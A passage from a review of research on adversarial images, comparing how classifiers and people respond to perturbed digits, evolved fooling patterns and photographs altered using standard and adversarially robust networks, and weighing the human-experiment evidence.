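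The attack succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Turning 32 pixels from black to white is a change with an L2 length of about 5.7. That is more than three times the largest L2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget permits, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values. People can easily see the added specks.

The researchers then showed samples to 349 people recruited online and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), and 71% when it had changed more. The group sizes for the separate tests add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one test.

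About 97% of the attacks succeeded below that threshold, so most of these altered digits belong in the machine-only region. The paper also concludes that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the test asked them to name the digit, which they could do even if they noticed the changes. The recognition rates don't show what people saw when they were wrong. Some may have made the same mistake as LeNet, such as reading a 4 as a 9, and others may have seen only a smudge.

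### Patterns that networks call objects

The same attack also works on a blank image, from which Papernot and colleagues produced a pattern for each of the ten digits. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already used an evolutionary method to make many such patterns, which they called fooling images. A program keeps the best image found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaces that image.

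The images were generated with two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates separately, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes, curves and repeated shapes. With either encoding, LeNet soon labelled patterns as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had images above 99%. With the indirect encoding, its median confidence reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

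Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it is possible to produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that networks label with high confidence. They did not test on people whether the images were unrecognizable, and they qualified the claim by remarking that, for many of the images, someone who knows the label can begin to see why the network gave that label. For example, the "baseball" pattern has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons.

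Fooling images have no original label, so the question is whether people see in them the same resemblance that the network responds to.

### Asking people to guess the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, studied that question in eight experiments on five sets of images. They told participants that a machine names what it sees in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. In seven of the experiments, participants had to guess the machine's answer.

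The first four experiments used 48 of the indirectly encoded patterns. In the first, participants chose between the network's label and a random one. In the second, they chose between the network's top two labels, which for a round golden blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". The third experiment showed all 48 labels at once. The fourth did too, but asked "What is this?" and did not mention a machine. In another experiment, participants picked which of eight of the static images best matched a given label.

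The remaining three experiments started from recognisable things:

- 100 digits altered by Papernot and colleagues' attack;
- 22 photographs with a patch of adversarial noise near a corner;
- 106 computer-rendered objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a network report a power drill.

In every experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants "agreed with the machine at above-chance rates". A participant counted as agreeing if they matched the network more often than a guesser would on average. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser averages one match, so two were enough. Zhou and Firestone preferred this measure to raw accuracy because accuracy also depends on attention, motivation and time spent on each image. They concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine errors than people had supposed, and described the result of their first experiment as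 "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices".

### What the digit experiment asked

The digit experiment and the study by Papernot and colleagues asked different questions, though their results seem to contradict each other. In the digit experiment, 89% of participants identified the network's wrong answers at above-chance rates. Zhou and Firestone showed them ten clean digits beside each altered one and told them to pick the best match "aside from its original identity". That instruction ruled out the original digit, leaving nine possible answers. Zhou and Firestone describe this as asking which digit people would have picked if they could not give their first impression.

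The digit experiment measured second choices, because a participant who plainly saw a 4 had to name something else. Similarly, in the experiments with photographs and rendered objects, participants chose between the network's wrong label and another wrong label, so someone looking at an orange could not answer "orange". None of the three experiments could show that an image fooled people as well as the network.

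Even as a measure of second choices, the digit result is weak. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) reanalysed the published data and found that participants mostly answered "8", whatever digit the network had reported, possibly because the attack adds bright pixels and an 8 has more strokes than most digits. The reanalysis attributes the above-chance agreement to this habit, but the habit cannot fully explain it. If the network reports each digit equally often, someone who always answers "8" matches it about one time in ten, which is no better than guessing. Average agreement was 16%, against 11% by chance, so people must have picked up a little information about the network's answer from the images.

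The reanalysis also found that only 15.1% of participants did significantly better than chance on the digits. However, its code uses a 99% confidence interval for this experiment, so fewer than 1% of people guessing at random would score that well. A minority of participants therefore detected something of the network's answer, but most showed no clear sign of it.

### From counting people to counting answers

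Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people above chance doesn't show how often people and the network agree. They illustrated this with imaginary blindfolded participants who choose among 48 labels at random for 48 images. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% of the blindfolded people no match, 37.2% exactly one, and 26.4% two or more. Zhou and Firestone's measure counts everyone with two or more matches and half of those with exactly one, so it would report that 45% of blindfolded people agree with the machine.

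Dujmović and colleagues instead averaged the share of images on which each participant agreed with the network. The table shows this average beside the original measure.

| Images | Choice | Participants counted as agreeing | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same patterns | network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
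| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static patterns | which image fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | nine digits other than the original | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 rendered objects | network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

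Mean agreement is above chance in every row but often low. In the two experiments with 48 labels, participants matched the network on fewer than five images on average, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half the images.

Some patterns must have been much easier to match to the network's label than others. A person could score 10% by narrowing the 48 labels to about ten that share a colour or shape with the pattern and guessing among them. Someone who could do this for every pattern would score about 90% when choosing between the network's label and a random one, because the random label would usually be outside the shortlist. People scored 74% on that choice.

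Agreement with the network varied by image. The "chainlink fence" pattern looks like a chainlink fence, and participants often chose that label. On 21 of the 48 patterns, participants agreed with the network at or below the rate expected by chance. For about three-quarters of the patterns, the most popular human answer differed from the network's, and the network's label ranked ninth or tenth on average.

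Participants scored better relative to chance on the static images than on the digits, but all eight static images stayed on the screen throughout the experiment, and accuracy rose from trial to trial. Zhou and Firestone took this rise as a sign that people can learn to decipher such images. The 2019 reanalysis suggests that participants were ruling out images they had already matched to other labels. Elimination alone would not raise a pure guesser's accuracy above 12.5%, so people must have seen some resemblance, but elimination could have made a faint resemblance look stronger.

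### When the wrong labels are plausible

If people were guessing from colour and shape, they should do much worse when the alternative label also fits the picture. Zhou and Firestone had already tested this by having people choose between the network's first and second choices. Agreement with the network fell to 61.6%, still above chance, and they concluded that people notice "deeper features" than colour or general shape. Dujmović and colleagues replied that when a network is more than 99% confident in its first choice, its second choice may not be the alternative people find most tempting.

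They therefore chose the competing labels by eye. One pattern, which AlexNet labels a volcano, contains a fluorescent orange curve, so they offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all look like such a curve. A hundred people labelled ten such patterns, choosing each time between AlexNet's label and three plausible alternatives. Another hundred labelled the same patterns with three wrong alternatives drawn at random. Mean agreement with AlexNet was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with plausible ones, where chance was 25%. AlexNet had all 1,000 labels available and gave its own label over 99% confidence.

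This is the strongest evidence that most of the agreement came from ruling out bad options. But the researchers had selected labels that looked right to them, so other people were likely to find them tempting too. The experiment shows that these patterns don't lead people to one label the way they lead the network, but it cannot show how people would do with all thousand labels.

Another experiment used different patterns for the same ten classes. One group of participants picked the most and least convincing of five patterns that the network assigned to each class. New participants then labelled the chosen patterns, selecting from the network's label and random alternatives. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing patterns and below 25% for the least convincing, though the network was equally confident in both. Agreement on one "penguin" pattern therefore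 does not show that people and the network recognise penguins in similar ways.

In two further experiments, researchers looked for images on which people do no better than chance. For patterns that LeNet reads as digits, people agreed with the network 13.5% of the time when the patterns were indirectly encoded and 10.4% when they were directly encoded, where chance was 10%. The researchers then made new static images by gradient steps against AlexNet and the more recent ResNet-18. They asked 200 people which of three images contained an object of a given class, with photographs of that class for comparison. People did no better than chance overall, and no single image scored significantly above it. This gives some experimental support to researchers who judge by eye that such samples look like static.

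The last experiment tested whether images that transfer between networks also transfer to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 evolved patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled identically, and left out any that looked like the object named. When the alternative labels were random, people again chose the networks' label more often than chance. Agreement was slightly below chance when the researchers used plausible alternatives based on suggestions from 20 other people. Using these suggestions partly answers the objection that the researchers had picked the competing labels themselves.

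The result bears on Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if adversarial noise is visible, transfers well, and fools a system that otherwise recognises images as well as people do. The patterns resemble their targets more than they resemble random objects, but they resemble other things just as much.

### Firestone's reply

Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife*, which published the reviews with the researchers' answers. His main defence was that he and Zhou had set out to refute a narrow claim, that fooling images are totally unrecognisable. Anh Nguyen had written to him that this phrase "might have been an overstatement". Firestone compared the claim to saying that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose even a little weight. He also pointed out that a score of 88% is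 more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% readers might assume.

Both points are correct, and the new analysis supports the narrow claim, since mean agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. But Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's group had claimed only that it is *possible* to produce unrecognisable images, which is still true. They also noted that Zhou and Firestone went beyond the narrow claim when they wrote of "deeper features" and asked whether the human mind resembles these networks.

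Firestone accepted that people's answers for the new static images were at chance, but suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain this. If a network responds to differences too fine for the eye, people may miss them even if they recognise objects the same way the network does. Dujmović and colleagues had argued against this explanation for the evolved patterns, because the same method produces both patterns that people can interpret and patterns that they can't. That argument doesn't apply to the new static, because people failed on every image.

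*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020), a separate paper from Firestone's laboratory, defends forced choices on the grounds that people often know more than they can report, so asking them to describe an image or a sound underestimates what they perceive. Its example is adversarial speech, recordings that a speech-recognition program can transcribe but that people reportedly hear as noise. In an earlier study, nobody could write down the hidden messages. Lepori and Firestone found that people could still complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums posed in the recordings, and could tell the recordings from reversed versions.

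This is good evidence that a sensitive test can reveal understanding that an open question misses. But the recordings began as real speech, from which a program removed the features that the recogniser does not use. When people work out the message, they and the machine are both right, because the message was in the original recording. A fooling image never contained a bagel, so people who choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" in a forced choice might partly see a bagel, or might only think that "bagel" fits a golden blob better.

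### Guessing an error and sharing it

A person can therefore guess a network's answer without sharing it, just as a teacher can see why a pupil made a mistake without agreeing with the pupil. Guessing requires only a visible clue that makes the network's answer likelier than the other options. A person would share the network's error only if they gave the same wrong answer as their own when the right answer was also available.

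Zhou and Firestone accept much of this distinction. They think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, and compare the patterns to a cloud that looks *like* a dog but doesn't look as if it *is* one. A network with a fixed list of classes cannot express that difference, which they take as a reason to doubt that networks really "recognise" the images either. On their view, both people and networks may simply be picking the best label available.

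That argument makes the comparison fairer to the networks. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's broader position that researchers should limit people like machines, limit machines like people, and fit the task to whichever they are testing. But giving people only a network's choices removes the answers that would show whether they were fooled. Even the experiment that asked "What is this?" offered only the 48 labels, with no way to say that the pattern was nothing in particular. Its result, 10.0%, was almost the same as when people guessed the machine's answer, as one would expect if they picked the best-fitting label both times.

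Zhou and Firestone showed that many fooling images contain clues people can use to predict a network's answer. Dujmović and colleagues found that these clues rarely single out that answer and that some fooling images offer people none. Neither result shows that people make the same errors as the network. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda photograph even under forced choice, but they did not test perturbations that faint. For the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues' experiment is still the relevant one because it let people give the original answer. People did so about nine times in ten at the distortions most attacks need.

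## Whether faint perturbations also sway human judgement

Asking people to name an altered image, as Papernot and colleagues did with digits, can miss an influence too weak to change their answer. Two linked studies from Google tested for such an influence with photographs, using perturbations designed using standard neural networks. In the later study, the faintest perturbations changed each pixel value by at most two levels out of 255, so people had very little visible change to base a guess on.

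### Photographs flashed for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues wanted perturbations with the best possible chance of transferring to people. They took six familiar classes from ImageNet and arranged them in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph they computed a perturbation that pushed it towards the other class in its pair on ten networks at once. To combine the networks' probabilities, they used a geometric mean:

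P(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(y | x) )

Here Pₖ is the probability that network k gives to class y. This kind of average drops close to zero if even one Pₖ is extremely small, so the attack has to find a pattern that works on all ten networks. The researchers kept only the photographs for which it found one.

They also put a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less sharply away from the centre of gaze. The layer blurs the picture more towards its edges, based on measurements from macaques. Without it, the attack could put much of its perturbation into fine detail near the edge of the picture, where a person looking at the centre would not see it.

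The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. To leave room for the change, the researchers first compressed each photograph's values into the range from 40 to 215, so 32 levels was 18% of the remaining range. People could see the perturbation on the screen.

Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial they looked at a cross, then saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, stop people from processing the photograph after it disappears. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

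One reason for rushing viewers was to make small effects easier to detect. Suppose that a viewer's evidence usually favours the right class over the wrong one, with normally distributed noise, and that a perturbation shrinks this margin by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. That would raise a 1% error rate on clean photographs to about 1.7%, but a 25% error rate to about 32%.

The researchers' other reason was that brief viewing leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The ten networks pass signals in one direction only, so a hurried person might resemble them more closely. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* gives grounds to doubt this. It compared people's and networks' errors at six viewing times from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds and traced the differences to early processing.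 But the experiment used ordinary image corruptions, so it didn't directly test how hurried people respond to adversarial perturbations.

### What the flipped perturbation rules out

Any noise makes a briefly seen photograph harder to recognise, so extra errors on the altered photographs would prove little by themselves. For comparison, Elsayed's group flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation has the same maximum change and almost the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture.

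The researchers tested two networks that they had not used to design the perturbations, one of which had some adversarial training. Both networks gave the target label to most of the adversarial photographs but to at most 1.5% of the flipped ones. The table shows the networks' results beside the number of people who were less accurate on adversarial photographs than on clean or flipped ones.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than on flipped ones | Target label from the two networks |
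|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87% and 89% |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85% and 87% |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57% and 74% |

The 38 participants supplied 91 comparisons, since many did more than one pair. In 61 comparisons, the person did worse with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. About 45 would be expected if the flip made no difference. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the average gap was between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The corresponding gap for the two networks was between 57 and 88 points.

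Flipping the perturbation upside down does not control for which parts of the photograph it covers. An attack that makes a network classify a cat as a dog may obscure the cat's ears and whiskers, while the flipped version obscures the carpet. People who see the unflipped version would then lose evidence for "cat" without gaining any for "dog", but with only those two choices, they would still answer "dog" more often.

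### When both answers are wrong

To test whether the perturbation merely hid features of the image, the researchers added a condition in which neither answer was correct, such as an airplane that people had to label a cat or a dog. They called this the "false" condition and raised the limit on the perturbation slightly, to 40 levels. An airplane has no cat or dog features to hide, so if the perturbation only hid features, people would have no reason to prefer the class it targeted.

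People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three pairs. This is the best evidence in the 2018 study that people can pick up information about the target class from the perturbations, since both answers were wrong and general damage to the picture could not favour the target.

The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, yet that pair gave the weakest evidence in the comparison with flipped perturbations (p = 0.05, against p < 0.001 for the other two). It also had the fewest participants, which may partly explain this. People answered fastest in the pair with the strongest bias, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that they were more confident there, but a pattern across three pairs is weak evidence.

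### How much depends on the hurry

The 2018 paper concluded that the true class usually remained obvious to people who looked for longer. In slides for a similarly titled talk that September, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. In their example, four of the six people who briefly saw an altered picture of a spider called it a snake, but none of the 13 who answered a later survey without a time limit did. They also show an altered picture of a dog that all seven hurried viewers called a cat, compared with two of seven for the clean photograph. These are striking examples with very few viewers each, so they are weak evidence about the average picture.

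Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) got a less clear-cut result in a larger test, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They asked 50 people to tell cats from dogs at the same budget with no time limit. The participants made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial photographs and 8.9% of the flipped ones. This 4.6-point difference is near the lower end of the range for hurried viewers, so at 32 levels some effect remains even with unlimited viewing time.

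The 2023 team acknowledged that this could mean the perturbations partly obscure the picture, since looking longer doesn't reveal obscured features. Either way, people answered correctly more than 86% of the time. Most of these photographs therefore count as fooling only the machine, though a few may be too ambiguous to qualify.

### Choosing between two versions of one picture

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is the brief-viewing study from the 2018 paper, with the same 38 people and the same numbers in each pair, so it does not count as a replication. All seven researchers from the 2018 paper also worked on the later one. The new evidence is in Experiments 2 to 5, which removed the time limit and cut the perturbation budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

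In these experiments, people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like a given class. If both versions show an omelette and the question is which looks more like a cat, the omelette gives no reason to prefer either, so it is less likely to hide any effect the perturbations have.

The team designed the perturbations for Experiments 2 to 4 on six networks. Participants worked at home on screens of different sizes, so the attack also had to survive random rotations of up to 30 degrees, shrinking to as little as half size, and sideways or vertical shifts. With t for such a random change and x′ for the altered version of photograph x, the attack solves

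maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Each experiment had four conditions, each with different target classes and roughly 100 people. Participants answered 96 questions, plus eight checks with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered cat or an unaltered dog looks more like a cat. The program stopped early for people who failed these checks, and the team discarded their data.

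The table uses "cat" as an example throughout. The percentages are 95% confidence intervals for how often people made the predicted choice, where guessing gives 50%. The figures for Experiments 2 to 4 are averages over the four budgets.

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Predicted choice | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, or less | 389 | 53% to 55% | Sharpening or blurring could have the same effect |
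| 3 | Another object pushed towards "cat", or given the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% | One version may look more distorted |
| 4 | Another object pushed towards "cat", or towards "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% | The question makes little sense |
| 5 | Another object pushed towards "cat" by one kind of network, or by another | 396 | 60% to 63% for self-attention networks | People may prefer one style of perturbation |

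The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, because people can sensibly say which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But an attack might raise the network's "cat" score by sharpening the animal's outline and lower it by blurring the outline. People would then pick the clearer picture without responding to anything specific to cats.

Sharpening is a less likely explanation in Experiment 3, because making a picture of an omelette sharper would not make it look more like a cat. The comparison picture carried the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, since the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, a perturbation can still be more visible in one orientation than in its mirror image. The team found that people did see the unmirrored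 versions as more distorted, but a further analysis indicated that they had not used distortion to decide which picture looked more like the target.

Experiment 4 deals with both problems by using two questions about the same pair. In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the less distorted version would pick the same picture both times and match the prediction for only one of the questions, which averages out to 50%. Confusion about what it means for an omelette to look like a truck would also push the score towards 50%, so it could hide a real effect but not create one.

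This makes Experiment 4 the most convincing of the set, but its choice of image classes limits how specific its result is. The four pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, each an animal and a manufactured object. People might therefore have given the predicted answer by picking up a difference as general as furry texture versus straight edges, without any hint of a cat in particular. The false condition of 2018 did pair similar classes, such as cats with dogs, but at a budget of 40 levels and under time pressure.

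### How large the bias is

In Experiment 4, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at the smallest perturbation budget, two levels. The average across all four budgets was about 56%, so the three larger ones must have averaged roughly 57%. The bias grew with the budget in all three experiments.

A rate of 52% means one extra predicted choice in every 50. If the four budgets appeared equally often, each person answered 24 questions at the smallest one, so the perturbations changed about half an answer per person. This is too small to detect in an individual. The reported statistics imply a spread between participants of about 11 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 10 if each person tossed a coin 24 times. The effect is detectable only across thousands of answers, with p-values of 0.002 or below in each of Experiments 2, 3 and 4.

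In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between two virtually identical pictures. They connect this with many studies in which weak signals influence people's choices without their awareness. Lepori and Firestone's defence of forced choices rests on the same idea, and it is more persuasive here than for the fooling images, because a two-level change gives participants no visible shape to reason about. The instructions did mention that the researchers would compare people's answers with a machine's, so some participants may have tried to guess what a machine would say, but they could only have guessed better than chance if they had picked up something from the perturbation.

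The team also tested whether a few unusual photographs had produced the result, and found that the bias was spread fairly evenly across the pictures. The most visible perturbations, such as textures added to a plain sky, did not sway people more easily than the others.

The team also ran the test on a network that it had not used to design the perturbations. At the two-level budget, the network's choice between the two versions matched the prediction on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people. The comparison is fair because both chose between the same kinds of pictures. Inattention explains little of the gap. Even if people had answered at random on half of all trials, they would have matched the prediction on only 54% of the other half.

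Pictures that swayed this network more also tended to sway people more, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These values probably understate the agreement, because each pair of pictures received only about 24 answers, so much of the variation from picture to picture is chance.

### Biasing a judgement and reversing it

When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants a single altered photograph and asked what it was, the participants made relatively few errors, even with a perturbation of 16 levels. The same kind of perturbation influenced choices in Experiments 2 to 4, but here it rarely changed the name people gave.

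These results fit together if one considers what each task compares. Let e(c, x) stand for the evidence a viewer has that picture x shows class c. To misname an altered omelette as a cat, a person needs

e(cat, x′) > e(omelette, x′)

To pick it as the more cat-like of two versions, x′ and x″, a person only needs

e(cat, x′) > e(cat, x″)

In the first comparison, the evidence for the omelette is overwhelming, so a trace of cat doesn't change what the image is called. The second comparison leaves out the omelette, and its two sides are so nearly equal that a trace of cat is enough to change some of the choices.

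If the noise in people's judgements is normally distributed, a 52% choice rate corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% to about 0.18. The other network's 85.3% corresponds to 1.05, about 21 times the human shift at the same budget. If people misname 1% of clean photographs, and the noise is similar when they name a picture, a shift of 0.05 would raise their error rate to about 1.1%, and 0.18 would raise it to about 1.6%. Detecting the smaller increase would take thousands of answers.

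So these photographs belong in the machine-only region, although the perturbation does move human judgement slightly in the same direction as the network's, but not nearly enough to cross the human decision boundary. People therefore give a very small weight to some of the patterns described earlier as ones that networks use and people ignore.

Small biases could still matter when many people are choosing between options they like almost equally. Both papers mention the possibility of altering a face to look more trustworthy, but neither tests it. The experiments cover only object classes, and a two-point shift in which omelette image people judge more cat-like does not show that such changes would affect how people vote or what they buy.

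### What people and networks might have in common

Veerabadran's group attribute the bias to a shared sensitivity to "higher-order statistics" of natural images. Low-order statistics include a picture's average brightness, its contrast and how similar neighbouring pixels are. Higher-order statistics describe relationships among many pixels, such as a contour that continues across a gap. On this account, networks learn from photographs some of the same regularities that people learn from the world, and an attack on the networks exploits some of these shared regularities.

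The team repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from convolutional networks and from self-attention networks, the kind used in vision transformers. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image, a design inspired by the visual system. Self-attention networks let distant parts of an image influence each other directly, which has no close parallel in the early visual cortex. People made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, both reliably above 50% and not reliably different from each other. If two such different designs both predict human choices, one design's resemblance to the brain's wiring can't be the main reason.

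Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly at 16 levels. Each kind pushed the same photograph towards the same class, and people preferred the self-attention version by a clear margin. The team suggest that self-attention networks represent images more as people do, because they rely more on shape. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, often aligned with edges already in the photograph, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges.

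However, this preference is hard to reconcile with the repeat of Experiment 4. If self-attention perturbations added enough extra "cat" for people to choose them over convolutional ones about 61% of the time, people should have chosen them over a perturbation aimed at "truck" at least as often. They did so only 52.5% of the time. A difference in perturbation budgets might explain some of this gap. But participants in Experiment 5 answered only one question about each pair, so their answers could not separate resemblance to a cat from a liking for tidier edges, and the edges may well explain most of the preference. The team did rule out differences in brightness and contrast.

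Obscuring may explain part of the extra errors at 32 levels, and sharpening may explain part of the results of Experiment 2. But neither explains why people in Experiment 4 changed their choice when the question changed, or why they favoured the targeted class when both answers were wrong. Those results require some sensitivity to class-specific patterns. It is less certain that the patterns are "higher-order", because nobody varied the statistics directly and the split between animals and objects could reflect fairly simple differences in texture.

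Bartoldson and colleagues mention another possible link. People recognise objects using a narrow band of spatial detail, and networks use a wider band that includes it. A perturbation spread over the network's band would fall partly within the human one, which could explain why people are affected, but only slightly. This is compatible with the statistical account because it concerns the scale of the patterns, not their content.

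Researchers have also not settled why people are so much less affected. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that could matter: people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, represent a scene as separate objects in three dimensions, and have brains full of feedback connections. Other researchers have found that making networks more like people in each of these ways makes them somewhat more robust. None of the five experiments separates the effects of the four differences, and the bias persists in the untimed ones, which remove the time pressure that was supposed to limit feedback.

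No independent group seems to have repeated Experiments 2 to 4 since 2023, but the experiments support one another, having found a bias in all twelve conditions with over a thousand participants in total. Evidence from the brain is more mixed. Veerabadran's group cite an earlier brain-imaging study in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise, as it must if the difference is to affect people's choices. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of people viewing ordinary photographs to study network models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. As its full title states, perturbations revealed brain-like directions of change in models built on robust networks, "but not standard" ones. If that also holds for what people see, standard networks were a poor choice for finding perturbations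 that sway them, and the small biases found at Google reflect those networks more than the limits of human susceptibility.

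## Perturbations designed on robust networks that change what people see

Gaziv and colleagues had already tested people on perturbations made with four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. One was a standard network, and the other three were robust networks trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people's answers, but those from the network trained at a budget of 3 could make most people name a different animal.

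### Nine animals and four design networks

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes, many of them dog breeds, into nine familiar ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The 119 participants took part online. In each trial, they saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen, and then pressed one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit.

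The researchers used two kinds of attack, both with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. Disruption raises the design network's loss for the original label without specifying a new one, like the attack in adversarial training. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label, so it can push an image of a dog towards any of the other eight animals.

Online participants sometimes stop paying attention, so the researchers mixed in plain circles and triangles, which an attentive person should always name correctly. If someone answers at random on a share γ of trials, the observed rate p′ of any answer is

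p′ = (1 − γ) · p + γ/9

and solving for p gives the rate for full attention. The average γ was 4.9%, so the correction is small. An observed rate of 57.6% becomes 60%.

The researchers focused on budgets up to 30 because random noise of that size hardly affects people. According to the supplement to the published version, retitled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misnamed 11.6% of clean photographs and 13.4% of noisy ones, a difference within the margin of error.

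### What people reported

At a budget of 30, disruption perturbations from the network trained at 3 led people to miss the original category in about 90% of reports. Someone who saw nothing recognizable and guessed at random would also miss it eight times in nine, or 89% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show whether people saw another animal or just a mess.

The targeted perturbations are more informative. At the same budget, people chose the prescribed animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for blind guessing. That 11% is a high baseline, because people looking at a clean photograph rarely pick any particular wrong animal. They made errors 11.6% of the time, which would be about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong answers if the errors were spread evenly.

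People chose the target no more often for photographs blended with a picture of the target than for clean photographs. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 units apart, so moving 30 units from one towards another gives a mixture of roughly 77% original and 23% target.

Training at 10 also produced perturbations that reached about 60%, but training at 1 was much less effective. The researchers measured efficiency by the budget at which people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time. This budget was about 9 for the network trained at 3 and about 11 for the one trained at 10. With perturbations from the standard network, people never chose the target that often.

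The results did not depend much on the starting picture. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from outside ImageNet, 55% for pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% when the researchers started from static. Some of the images made from static were unconvincing, so the forced choice may have inflated that last figure.

To compare people with machines, the researchers showed the same pictures to a second network with the same architecture and training budget as the design network but different random starting weights. This is fairer than comparing people with the design network itself, because the attack used that network's gradients. People needed about twice the perturbation that the second network did to reach the same disruption rate.

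That gap may overstate how robust people are. The matched network learned from the same photographs as the design network, while people did not, so a perturbation probably loses more of its effect when shown to a person. For this reason, Gaziv and colleagues treat their human results as lower bounds. With a better model of human vision, researchers might find smaller changes that work.

In a separate test at a budget of 20, the disruption rate stayed roughly constant for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Haste therefore did not cause the errors, though it may have caused many of those in Google's brief-viewing experiment.

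### Why the design network matters

A simplified calculation shows what adversarial training removes. If a pattern u has L2 length 1, and u · x averages +a for images of one class and −a for images of another, then u is a useful feature in the sense defined earlier. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift u · x by up to ε towards the wrong class, which cuts the average margin from a to a − ε.

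If a is smaller than ε, the pattern indicates the wrong class on average in attacked images. A network trained on images attacked with budget ε learns to ignore the pattern, while a standard network, trained only on unattacked images, continues to use it.

For a budget of 3, this rules out patterns that separate the classes by less than 3 on either side of the midpoint. A change of size 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, shifts each value by only about two brightness levels. An attack on a standard network can exploit these faint patterns, but an attack on a robust network has to change something larger, often something people also use, such as the shape of an ear.

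The same calculation suggests why training at 10 was no better than training at 3. A network trained at 10 also has to ignore patterns whose a is between 3 and 10, and some of those may be visible details that help people recognise animals. Gaziv's group do not explain the result, but they infer that there is a best level of robustness for influencing people.

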